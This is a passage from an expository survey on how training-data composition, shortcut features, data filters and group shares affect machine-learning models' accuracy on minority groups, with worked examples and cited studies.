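When the features agree in 95% of images, using the crossing reduces the errors in 10,000 images from about 787 to 404, but it raises the errors among the 500 images where the features disagree from about 39 to 145. A developer who looks only at the average would see a much better detector. Yet the rule that ignores the crossing would be more accurate overall wherever the features disagree in more than about a fifth of images.

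These are the best weights for unlimited data, so collecting a hundred times as many images in the same proportions would not change them. The exact figures depend on both features being equally clear and the rule being linear. A nonlinear rule could cap the influence of the crossing, but the most accurate one would still use it, because the crossing carries information about pedestrians.

A model may also learn the shortcut before the true feature. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task in which the label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input is informative alone. The model is trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts its parameters after each small batch of examples. Early in training, the shortcut grows exponentially fast and dominates the other features. As the number of input dimensions increases, accuracy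 approaches 100% in the majority and 0% in the minority. But the full proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as the dimensions increase, so it doesn't cover a group that stays at 5%.

### Models that fit every training example

One response to a shortcut is to give the minority more weight. In the crossing example, giving the two groups equal total weight would return *w* to zero. Reweighting can stop working when a model is overparameterised, meaning it has more than enough parameters to get every training example right.

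*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) explains this by counting how many examples the model must memorise. Suppose crossings are always perfectly visible, so the shortcut is wrong only in the 500 images where the features disagree. A person's shape is a noisier clue, and used alone it gives the wrong answer in about 787 of the 10,000 images. A model that relies on crossings can reach zero training error by memorising 500 images, but one that relies on shape has to memorise about 787. If training tends towards the solution that requires less memorising, the model ends up using the shortcut. If the features disagreed in 1,000 images, relying on shape would require less memorising.

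The tendency to memorise less can be explained mathematically in linear models. Each memorised example requires a large weight on details peculiar to that example. Among linear models that fit the data with a given margin, standard training approaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Sagawa and colleagues show that this sum grows with the number of minority examples if the model uses only the shortcut, and with the total number of examples if it uses only the true feature.

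The theorem covers a linear model with one true feature, one shortcut and many pure-noise features, which the model can use to memorise training examples. It assumes that at least 2,000 of every 2,001 training examples belong to the majority, that the minority has at least 100 examples, and that the shortcut is almost free of noise while the true feature is noisier. With enough noise features, the worst-group error is then at least two-thirds, which is worse than guessing. In a comparable case with unlimited data and no noise features, training that weights the groups equally keeps the worst-group error below one-quarter.

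Extra weight on the minority makes no difference to the overparameterised model in this theorem. The loss on every example can approach zero, and multiplying a minority example's loss by nineteen still leaves it close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues note that weighted and unweighted training converge to the same classifier.

They also trained networks of different sizes to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men are rare, and gave each group equal total weight. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6% on test images, while networks large enough to fit every training photograph exceeded 60%. Average error fell as the networks grew. With plain average-loss training, the worst group did badly at every size, so greater size undid the benefit of reweighting in these experiments but didn't create the problem. In simulations, the harm from size disappeared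 when the researchers made the groups equally large or removed the shortcut.

Feldman's theory and the theorem of Sagawa and colleagues appear to disagree about whether memorising rare examples is good because they make different assumptions about the next example. Under Feldman's coupling assumption, a model that memorises one cyclist in drizzle also classifies other such cyclists correctly. In the theorem of Sagawa and colleagues, the model memorises an image through noise that no other image shares, so memorising it does not help the model classify the next image of the same kind.

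Later experiments suggest that increasing model size is often harmless. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that it did not increase worst-group error across several families of neural networks. Among models pretrained on other data, larger ones had better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, a dataset that pairs birds with land or water backgrounds, and on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained from scratch did not improve with size. *AGRO* (2022) also reports that larger models and better pretraining raised both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, but the gap between the two stayed the same. The theorem therefore shows only that size can hurt under particular conditions.

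### Users who leave

So far the training shares have been fixed. But many companies retrain their systems on data from current users, and people whom a product serves badly may stop using it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model what happens next. For each group,

users next round = users now × *ν*(*R*) + *b*,

where *R* is the group's current average loss, *ν*(*R*) is the fraction of users who stay, and *b* is the number of new arrivals. The fraction *ν* falls as the loss rises. Each round, the company trains a new model to minimise average loss over whoever is using the product at the time.

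Suppose A and B are speech recognisers instead of pedestrian detectors. A gets 2% of requests wrong for speakers with the majority accent and 30% for those with a minority accent, while B gets 3.5% and 12% wrong. If 1,000 new users with each accent arrive every round, and the fraction of each group that leaves equals its error rate, each group settles at *b*/*R* users.

| | Majority-accent users | Minority-accent users | Minority share | Average error |
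|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50,000 | 3,333 | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| Model B | 28,571 | 8,333 | 22.6% | 5.4% |

Average-loss training selects A when the minority's share of users is below 7.7% and B when it is above. A keeps the share at 6.3% and B keeps it at 22.6%, so either model can last indefinitely, although the two groups sign up in equal numbers. A company that starts with 47,500 majority users and 2,500 minority users would stay with A, and would see more users and a lower average error than B could achieve. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) similarly notes that in the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, overall accuracy can improve while a minority shrinks, because the minority counts for less and less of the average.

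Even a fair starting point may not last. Consider *k* groups with equal numbers of users and equal loss *R*, at a fixed point, where the numbers would stay constant if nothing disturbed them. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that, for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped ones with a single minimum), this point is unstable if

*ρ* > *k*(1 − *ν*(*R*)) / (−*ν*′(*R*)).

On the left, *ρ* measures how strongly a small change in the groups' shares affects their losses through retraining. It is the largest eigenvalue of *GH*⁻¹*G*ᵀ, where *G* contains the slopes of each group's loss with respect to the model's parameters and *H* is the curvature of the average loss. On the right, 1 − *ν* is the fraction of users who leave each round, and −*ν*′ is how sharply retention falls as the loss rises.

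Their simplest example has two groups and a model that predicts a single number *θ*. The right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and the loss is the squared error. At *θ* = 0, both groups have a loss of 1. The slopes are 2 and −2 and the curvature is 2, so *ρ* = (4 + 4)/2 = 4. If *ν*(*R*) = e⁻ᴿ, the right-hand side is 2(e − 1) ≈ 3.4, which is less than *ρ*, so the equal split is unstable. A chance lead of 100 users grows to about 110 in the next round, because the new average moves *θ* towards the larger group's answer and more of the other group leave. Eventually the model predicts the right answer for only one group.

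Faster turnover can prevent this. With *ν*(*R*) = e⁻²ᴿ, the right-hand side rises to about 6.4, and a lead of 100 shrinks to about 68. Fewer users stay from one round to the next, so the new arrivals, who come in equal numbers, do more to restore the balance.

The model assumes that users respond to their own group's average loss and that the company trains only on current users. These assumptions fit a dictation app better than a car's pedestrian detector, because pedestrians can't opt out of a detector in someone else's car. A company can also keep old recordings or pay for new ones. Hashimoto and colleagues propose a form of DRO that protects small groups without requiring data on who belongs to them.

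### Telling the causes apart

A 30% error rate in fog could come from a trade-off, too few foggy images or a shortcut. A developer can't identify the cause from the formulas, but the formulas predict different results for each cause if the developer changes the training data or the weights.

| Cause | Ten times as much data, same shares | More weight on the small group |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off between groups | Little change | Small group improves, majority gets worse |
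| Too few examples | Small group improves | Limited benefit |
| Shortcut, model too small to fit every example | Little change | Small group improves, majority gets worse |
| Shortcut, model fits every example | Little change | Possibly no effect |

Real systems can have several of these problems at once. For instance, a shortage of foggy images can make a model more likely to rely on a shortcut. Pretraining may also supply knowledge that the training set lacks. The 70.9% in the crossing example follows from choosing √2 for both features, but theory can't provide the corresponding numbers for a real street, and nobody knows them. Developers have to estimate them by training models on different data mixtures and measuring each group's error.

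## Audits of training data: what collection and filtering leave out

Each group's share of the training data depends on what people record, what developers collect and filter, and which examples annotators label. An audit counts the examples from each group before and after one of these steps.

Suppose that the developers of the invented pedestrian detector work in the region where 20% of driving takes place in low visibility. Their recording cars go out less often at night and in fog, a program discards blurred images, and annotators skip images in which they can't tell whether a person is present. At each of these steps, a low-visibility image is 60% as likely to get through as a clear one. The ratio of low-visibility to clear images starts at 20/80 = 0.25 and ends at

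0.25 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054,

so low visibility makes up about 5% of the training set. In general, a step that keeps a fraction *a* of a group's examples and a fraction *b* of all the others multiplies this ratio by *a*/*b*. None of the steps would look drastic in an audit of its own. The blur filter, for instance, takes the share from 13% to 8%.

### What people record and what crawlers collect

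Some common things are scarce online. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) mentions regions that digitised their historical records late or unevenly. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) studies African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Hip-hop lyrics in AAL are easy to find on the web, but transcripts of ordinary conversation are not.

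Most large collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. To build an image collection, developers look for pictures with alt text, a description that websites attach for people who use screen readers. This excludes images without alt text before any filter runs. On the home pages of the million most popular websites, 22.1% of images lack it, according to *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024).

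Websites can also block crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) examined FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. By August 2025, websites had blocked Common Crawl from the pages that supplied more than 20% of the text gathered before 2024. Average quality did not fall, and the share of newly crawled text that scored as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. But average quality can hold steady even if the mix of topics or regions changes.

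Geography is the best-documented gap in image collections. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) selected English captions that mention any of 20 common things, such as a house or a flag, from three widely used collections. They used a language model to find the place names in the captions and match them to countries. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. The correlation between a country's number of images and its GDP was 0.82.

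The choice of language explains part of this. In Spanish captions from one of the collections, South America's share was 26.4%, so many of the missing images exist but have no English caption. Captions are also an imperfect guide to where people take photographs, because most don't name a place. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) found a similar link with GDP in five collections, but Iceland was the most frequently mentioned country in one of them. Perhaps travellers name Iceland in captions more often than people elsewhere name the country they live in.

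A driving dataset has no captions, but each recording has a time and a place. Developers can use these to tell whether the sun had set and to look up the weather, then compare the shares of night, rain and fog with those in ordinary driving. Data recorded at all hours will still include too little rain if the cars stay in one dry city.

### How a quality filter works

Much of the raw web is spam, boilerplate or broken text, and billions of pages are too many to sort by hand. Developers therefore score each page with a program and remove some or all of the low-scoring pages.

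For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell reference text from ordinary web pages. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, describe a reproduction of it that uses Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as the reference. The method is logistic regression, which in its simplest form computes

score = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), with *s* = *b* + Σ *wⱼxⱼ*,

where *xⱼ* is how often word *j* appears on the page, *wⱼ* is that word's weight and *b* is a constant. Training gives positive weights to words that are more typical of the reference text. The score therefore measures how much a page resembles the reference, and an accurate page about blocked gutters may score badly because encyclopedias and novels seldom discuss gutters.

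FineWeb-Edu selects web pages using a language model's ratings instead of a reference collection. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model whose developers used FineWeb-Edu, describes the method. Meta's Llama 3 rated 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller model learned to predict the ratings. The smaller model then scored all of FineWeb, the parent collection. FineWeb-Edu keeps only the pages that scored at least 3, which excludes about 92% of the data.

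Captioned images are usually filtered with CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns a picture and a piece of text into two lists of numbers, *u* and *v*. CLIP is trained to make the lists for matching pairs point in the same direction. Cosine similarity, *u*·*v*/(|*u*||*v*|), measures how closely they agree and is 1 when the directions are identical. DataComp, a public benchmark for building image collections, keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity.

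A strict cutoff magnifies small differences between groups. Suppose scores in two groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the smaller group's average is half a standard deviation lower. A cutoff that keeps 30% of the larger group keeps 15% of the smaller one, about half the rate. A cutoff that keeps only 8% of the larger group keeps 2.8% of the smaller one, about a third of the rate.

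### Audits of text filters

In 2022 Suchin Gururangan and colleagues ran GPT-3's filter on articles from high-school newspapers. Lucy and colleagues report that the filter gave higher scores to text from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

Lucy and colleagues then searched the wider web and found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. They extracted each owner's interests, occupation and country where the page gave them, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. For the filters that produce scores, they simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. A filter unrelated to occupation would remove about 10% of every occupation's pages. The reproduction of GPT-3's filter removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. Pages by news correspondents and game developers were among the most likely to score in the top 10%.

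For the quality classifiers, a site's topic generally mattered more than its location. Location mattered more for filters meant to keep only English. One of them was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, partly because many of the Asian pages mix languages or contain local names that the filter misclassifies as another language. Unexpectedly, individuals' pages survived more often than organisations' pages, and a country's GDP had no significant link with its scores. The finding about wealthy school districts therefore doesn't extend in any simple way to wealthy countries. The study also ran each filter alone, whereas developers usually run several in a row.

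Google used a cruder method to filter C4, the web text behind its T5 model, discarding any page that contained a term from a blocklist of mostly sexual words. Jesse Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that the blocklist disproportionately removed African American Language (AAL) and mentions of minority identities. Deas and colleagues found that it cut the whole collection from 395 million documents to 365 million (8%), but cut documents classified as AAL from 447,032 to 280,604 (37%).

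The classifier behind those counts makes many mistakes. When annotators who speak AAL checked a sample, they found features of AAL in 45% of the documents with a classifier probability just above 0.5, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 37% is therefore best read as the loss of text that resembles AAL.

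Newer filters still tend to disfavor African American Language (AAL). Deas and colleagues classified about 0.03% of FineWeb as AAL but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, a thirtyfold drop. Of the 16 automatic filters they tested for language, toxicity and quality, 13 gave AAL lower scores than mainstream English. However, most of the filters scored transcribed conversation above lyrics and tweets, so the shortage of such transcripts online may matter more than the filters.

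Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much style alone affects the scores of three current educational filters. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style and instructed it to keep the information the same. Average scores rose for every filter, and 5% to 7% of the pages moved from a rejected score to an accepted one. These filters can reject useful advice written in an informal style. They also favoured some subjects, such as science, over others.

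Filters meant to remove harmful content can also disproportionately remove mentions of particular groups. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that all the rule-based and classifier-based strategies it tested removed mentions of women at higher rates than mentions of men. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, collected sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 blocklist flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged slightly fewer of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7%). Because the sample includes only sentences flagged by at least one filter, these rates overstate how often an ordinary mention would be removed.

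### CLIP filtering in DataComp

Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's filter to 12.8 million pairs of images and captions, and it kept 3.84 million, or 30%. In a random sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5% of the captions were in English, and 48% of these passed. At those rates, only about 20% of the other captions would have passed, and English would make up about 57% of the captions that remained. The filter uses scores from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on English text, so an accurate caption in another language can easily get a low score.

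Face-analysis software labelled about 11,000 images that showed a single face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. Hong and colleagues call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removes a larger share of a group that is already scarce. The pattern did not hold throughout a separate analysis by race, in which faces grouped as white were by far the most common but passed the filter less often than faces grouped as Black or Latino. Both methods guess identity from appearance, and some of the differences may come from the source websites, since a stock-photo agency writes more careful captions than most people do.

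### The case for filtering

A developer with a fixed computing budget can train on only so many examples, so each broken one displaces a useful one. DataComp's best baseline results came from CLIP filtering. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, despite their criticisms, accept that quality classifiers have helped produce better language models. The C4 blocklist also removed many of the texts that the AAL-speaking annotators considered stereotyped or inappropriate for a model to produce.

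Filtering can help a group even when it reduces the group's share of the data. Suppose a model trains on a billion captioned images, with or without filtering. Without filtering, 0.5% of the images show fog, but only a fifth of those have a caption that fits, so the model trains on 1 million foggy images with fitting captions. If a filter lowers fog's share to 0.3% but raises the proportion of foggy images with fitting captions to 90%, the model trains on 2.7 million.

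Filtering works only if it mostly removes bad captions and leaves enough different images to fill the budget. It fails when it removes good examples because they are unfamiliar, as with the captions in other languages. Lucy and colleagues also cite a 2021 finding that removing too much text with a quality filter can worsen a language model's results on some tasks. Researchers usually judge a filter by an average benchmark score, which can rise while accuracy falls for a small group. The next section describes a relevant experiment with 100 billion training examples.

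### Labels and benchmarks

Examples that pass the filters still need usable labels, which in an image collection are the captions. A photograph of a foggy street captioned "Monday again" does little to teach a model what fog looks like. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) searched pictures and captions separately for the same list of concepts. In 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the collection, the picture and caption had no concept in common.

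When a language model supplies the labels, its errors pass into the filter. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, and these human ratings averaged 0.77 points below the language model's on the five-point scale. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports that language models can also give inconsistent ratings for a property as vague as "quality", so the dataset developers asked about narrower ones.

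Human annotators also disagree. The three in the AAL study largely agreed on whether a native speaker had written a text, but they agreed no more often than chance on whether it reinforced stereotypes. Filters built on different annotators' answers could therefore remove quite different documents.

Developers then use a benchmark to judge the model, and often the filter too. Nayeem and Rafiei searched 11 text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that differ between countries. American forms made up 62.4% to 94.4% of those they found, although in three benchmarks they were a minority once spelling was left out. Scoring rules can add to this skew. On the reading test DROP, correct answers rewritten in another valid spelling or format counted as exact matches only a third of the time. The sample was small, so the true fall in the exact-match rate could be anywhere from about 36 to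 92 percentage points.

All 16 resources in the study, including the five image collections, documented something about where their content came from, but none defined the people or settings that its results should represent. If a benchmark has the same gaps as the training data, a developer can't use it to tell that a filter has removed too much. Speech benchmarks have a similar problem with accents, which a later section covers.

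### From counts to errors

An audit can show that a group is scarce or missing, but not that the model fails on it. To relate frequency to errors, researchers have to test a model on many concepts whose frequency in the training data is known.

Udandarao and colleagues did this for 4,029 concepts, mostly objects and scenes. They counted a training example only if both the caption and an image-tagging program indicated the concept. Then they compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, including ten versions of CLIP. For CLIP, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

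accuracy ≈ *α* + *β* log₁₀ *f*,

where *f* is the number of training examples that contain the concept, and *α* and *β* depend on the model and the task. Each tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of points. If *β* were 8, for instance, going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 would add 8 points, and so would going from 10,000 to 100,000. By the same formula, a filter that halves a group's examples would cost about 2.4 points, while a thirtyfold cut would cost about 12.

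The relationship persisted when the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the tests, and when they examined models trained on synthetic images. In each collection, over two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare. These were mostly the same concepts across collections, so adding a second web collection is unlikely to fill the gaps in the first.

A further test covered 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. Forty versions of CLIP scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, though the gap was smaller for larger models. Some of the gap may not be due to rarity. A tropical kingbird, for example, looks much like several other birds and would be hard to identify even with plenty of photographs.

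Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on photographs of objects that had each appeared in its training data, but never all together. CLIP matched these photographs with their captions almost as well as it matched familiar combinations. Its performance depended on the geometric mean of the objects' separate frequencies, so one rare object was enough to lower it. The study covered only physical objects, so its findings may not apply to conditions such as fog.

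Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that CLIP is less accurate at naming objects shown in unusual combinations. They generated 200,000 images that each paired an object with something else, and measured how often the words for the two had appeared together in training captions, relative to chance. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the most unusual 5% of pairs than for the most usual 5%. The gap was only slightly smaller in the largest of four models, falling from 14.8 points to 13.4.

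Both results can be true, because matching a whole photograph to its caption is a different task from naming one object beside a distracting one. Qu and Xie's finding suggests that developers of the pedestrian detector should count pedestrians in fog, as well as pedestrians and fog separately. Adding such combinations to the training data may help only on images similar to those added. Qu and Xie found a gap of 10 points on ordinary photographs with small pictures of unrelated objects pasted in, and further training on similar edited photographs cut it to 1. The same training made little difference on the generated images.

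## Experiments that change how much data each group gets

Rare concepts may also be inherently harder to recognise, so the link between frequency and accuracy does not prove that scarcity causes the errors. To check, researchers train the same type of model on several mixtures of groups and test every version on the same examples. If a group's accuracy rises with its share of the training data, scarcity caused at least some of the errors.

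Most of these experiments keep the total number of training examples constant, because a model might otherwise improve just from having more data. Each example added to one group therefore replaces an example from another. The results show how much a group's own examples help performance on that group, compared with examples from other groups.

### Changing the shares

Rolf and colleagues made the first systematic comparison across several kinds of data, including photographs, book reviews and census records. In one task, a model had to decide whether a photograph showed something that moves by air or by land, and the two groups were animals and vehicles. The average loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images. Between those limits the average hardly changed, even though the loss within each group could change considerably. A developer could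 therefore shift the mixture towards the weaker group within that range without raising the average loss much.

The best mixture is hard to predict, though. Rolf and colleagues used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to estimate which group shares in a new training set would minimise the worst group's loss. The recommended mixtures did better on average than equal shares. But for a new set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one group ranged from almost zero to 82% across ten pilot samples.

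Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained models to detect 14 diseases in chest X-rays. They varied the proportion of women but kept the number of images and the number of cases of each disease the same. Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. When one sex made up only a quarter of the images, average performance on that sex was still significantly lower than with an equal split. With an equal split, the models did about as well on each sex as models trained on that sex alone.

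### Groups that do not need their own examples

In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy for many groups hardly depended on their share of the training data. They trained a model on a random sample of a dataset, then fine-tuned it (continued its training) on eleven mixtures of equal size, in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They repeated each experiment nine times with different starting models and samples.

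The researchers used four datasets: handwritten digits, chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and online comments. Each model chose between two labels, such as a toxic or non-toxic comment. They divided each dataset into pairs of groups in several ways, for instance by patients' sex or by whether a comment mentioned religion.

For each group, the researchers fitted a straight line to accuracy as a function of the group's share of the data. A slope of 0.10 means that accuracy is about 10 percentage points higher at a share of 100% than at 0%. Slopes ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table gives some of the averages for pairs of groups, both for fine-tuning the whole model and for changing only its last layer, which turns the representation into an answer.

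| Dataset | Groups | Slope, whole model | Slope, last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Source of the image | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Online comments | Sexual orientation mentioned or not | 0.094 | 0.000 |
| Skin lesions | Centre of the body or extremities | 0.082 | 0.010 |
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 0.034 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | Portable or fixed scanner | 0.026 | 0.014 |
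| Chest X-rays | Under or over 60 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Chest X-rays | Women or men | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Chest X-rays | White or non-white patients | −0.003 | −0.002 |

When the researchers divided the examples at random, whole-model slopes were between −0.010 and 0.008, so the last three rows may only reflect chance. A simpler partial explanation for the low slopes is that the starting model had already seen a random sample of every group, so a share of 0% meant no further examples rather than none at all. Effects were much stronger when Alloula and colleagues trained models from scratch.

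They checked three common explanations for why extra data helps some groups more than others: the group was scarce in the initial training data, the starting model did badly on it, or one label was much more common than the other within it. None of these explanations worked in all three real datasets. X-rays that showed support devices were scarce in the initial data, but adding more of them did not reduce the loss on that group. In the online comments, however, both starting accuracy and label imbalance correlated strongly with the benefit of extra data.

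### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues propose that a group needs its own examples if the model's internal, or latent, representation of it differs from that of the other group. They call this the latent separation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if a detector produces similar lists of numbers for pedestrians in fog and in sunshine, what it learns from sunny images also works in fog. If the lists are very different, the detector needs foggy images.

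They measure the difference with the total variation distance. Let *Z* be the representation and *Y* the label. For each label *y*, the distance between groups 0 and 1 is

TV is the maximum, over all regions *S*, of |P(*Z* in *S* | *Y* = *y*, group 1) − P(*Z* in *S* | *Y* = *y*, group 0)|.

It is 0 if the groups are distributed identically in representation space and 1 if they do not overlap. Comparing examples with the same label prevents two groups from looking different just because one contains more pedestrians.

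Suppose that developers train the last layer on two different mixtures, leaving the representation fixed. Let *a*′ and *a*″ be one group's accuracies under the two mixtures, and *A*′ and *A*″ the accuracies on all test examples. The theorem states that if TV is at most *ε* for both labels, then

|*a*′ − *a*″| ≤ 2*ε* + |*A*′ − *A*″|.

This is because the last layer divides representation space into one region for each answer. Among examples with a given label, the fraction of a group that falls in the correct region differs from the fraction of all examples that do by at most *ε*. The group's accuracy is therefore within *ε* of overall accuracy under each mixture, so the two changes can differ by at most 2*ε*. This reasoning works if accuracy gives both labels equal weight, as in the experiments, or if the groups contain the labels in equal proportions.

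If *ε* = 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, a new mixture could change a group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. The theorem does not predict how large the change will be when the groups are far apart. A small distance also does not mean that the model is accurate, since a model can represent two groups alike and fail on both.

The clearest test used handwritten digits. A model was trained to tell odd digits from even ones, and the researchers coloured half the digits red and half green. Colour was irrelevant to the task, and the distance between red and green digits was close to that between random groups. The distance between digits below 5 and the rest was about twice as large, at 0.17. As the hypothesis predicts, accuracy on either range of digits dropped sharply as its share of the training data fell, but accuracy on red or green digits stayed roughly constant when their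 share fell. The two pairs of groups had the same label proportions, starting accuracy and initial shares, so none of the three common explanations could account for the difference.

In the real datasets, the distance measured before fine-tuning correlated with how much a group's loss depended on its share of the data. Correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.93 when the researchers fine-tuned whole models or trained them from scratch. They also trained a model with a penalty for keeping groups apart, which reduced the distance by about 13% and the accuracy slope from 0.01 to 0.00. This result fits the hypothesis, but the effect was too small to establish causation.

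Developers could use the distance to decide which data to pay for. Alloula and colleagues tried this with two large radiology models trained on more than a million images each. The distances were largest between types of X-ray procedure and view, and balancing the data by procedure and view raised mean group accuracy by two to three percentage points. Balancing by sex or race had little effect. But the categories were coarse, so a smaller group among the white or non-white patients could still need more data. Estimates of the distance are also unreliable in small samples, where they tend to be too high.

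### Unbalanced mixtures that work equally well

Even when a group needs its own examples, it may not need an equal share. Pan and colleagues used their Gaussian model to calculate the adjusted accuracy for 49³ = 117,649 training mixtures of four groups, defined by the label and one other feature, as in the crossing example from the theory section. The balanced mixture achieved 0.921, and the best tenth of all mixtures achieved at least 0.918, so thousands of unbalanced mixtures were within 0.3 percentage points of the balanced one.

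In the crossing example, adjusted accuracy is 77% when images that contain a pedestrian or a crossing, but not both, make up 1% of the training data. It rises to 84% at a share of 5%, 90% at 20% and 92% at 50%. Raising the share from 1% to 5% therefore adds about seven points of accuracy, while raising it from 20% to 50% adds less than two.

In this theory no mixture can beat the balanced one, because the test gives equal weight to every group. But when Pan and colleagues trained models on 343 mixtures of each of four image and text datasets, some unbalanced mixtures did slightly better than the balanced one. With so many mixtures, a few could have come out ahead by chance.

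Their method also indicates which group to add next. For the crossing example, let *β* be the share of images with a pedestrian, *α*₊ the fraction of those that also have a crossing, and *α*₋ the fraction of images without a pedestrian that have no crossing. If *A* is the adjusted accuracy, its gradient is

∇*A* = (∂*A*/∂*α*₊, ∂*A*/∂*α*₋, ∂*A*/∂*β*).

A negative first component means accuracy would improve if more of the pedestrians were away from crossings. Developers estimate how clearly the model can distinguish each feature, calculate the gradient, change the mixture slightly in that direction and repeat. The path can differ from the direct route to equal shares, because the gradient points toward whichever change raises accuracy fastest.

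In one experiment with bird photographs, duplicating examples until the groups were equal in size left worst-group accuracy at about 37%. Duplicating them to reach the mixture suggested by the gradient raised it to 54%. Pan and colleagues had chosen the starting mixture because their theory predicted a large advantage there, so gains elsewhere may be smaller. The method also depends on estimates of how distinguishable the features are, and the calculation becomes harder as the number of groups grows.

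### One hundred billion images

A group can gain examples without gaining share if the whole dataset grows. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) collected 100 billion pairs of images and text from the web and drew random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion. Every model processed 100 billion examples during training, so each pair was used about 10 times in training on the larger subset and about 100 times on the smaller one. The models therefore differed in how many distinct examples they were trained on, but not in the amount of computation or the expected mix of groups.

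Increasing the training data from 10 billion pairs to 100 billion did not significantly change performance on standard benchmarks (*p* = 0.9), which mostly reflect Western content. The largest model's error rate on ImageNet fell only from 25.6% to 24.9%. But performance on benchmarks of cultural diversity improved significantly (*p* = 0.002). One of these uses Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from different countries and income levels. A medium-sized model's accuracy at guessing where the photographs came from rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

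This pattern is what one would expect if 10 billion pairs already contain plenty of examples of common Western concepts but too few of others. The gain was much smaller for naming the objects in Dollar Street, where the largest model's error rate fell from 48.6% to 47.4% and the gap in accuracy between income levels remained about 32 percentage points. The larger dataset helped mainly with recognising which country a stove comes from, which is a different skill from recognising that it is a stove.

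Wang and colleagues also tested the CLIP filtering described in the previous section. They compared 5 billion filtered English pairs with a random English sample of the same size. The filtered data gave better results on Western-centred benchmarks but worse ones on cultural diversity. A second filter, which they trained on multilingual data, also reduced performance on cultural diversity.

A separate experiment changed the shares of seven languages that together made up about 0.8% of the data, including Māori at 0.001%. Repeating examples until each language reached 1% clearly improved results in these languages and slightly worsened them in more common ones. Repetition added no new Māori captions, so part of the problem must have been that the model saw the existing ones too rarely.

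### When more data does not help

*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) repeated the chest X-ray experiment with one image per patient, because some patients had more than a hundred. The proportion of women in the training data affected the results for some diseases, consistent with Larrazabal and colleagues' findings. But in one dataset, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), models were worse at detecting a collapsed lung in women than in men even when trained only on images of women.

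Women's X-rays might be harder to read. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue can hide parts of the lung from human radiologists too. Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping out the lower two-fifths of every image, but the gap remained. In a second dataset, CheXpert, results for a collapsed lung were instead better for women. Models trained on either dataset showed a large gap only when tested on the NIH images, which suggests much of the cause lies in those images or their labels.

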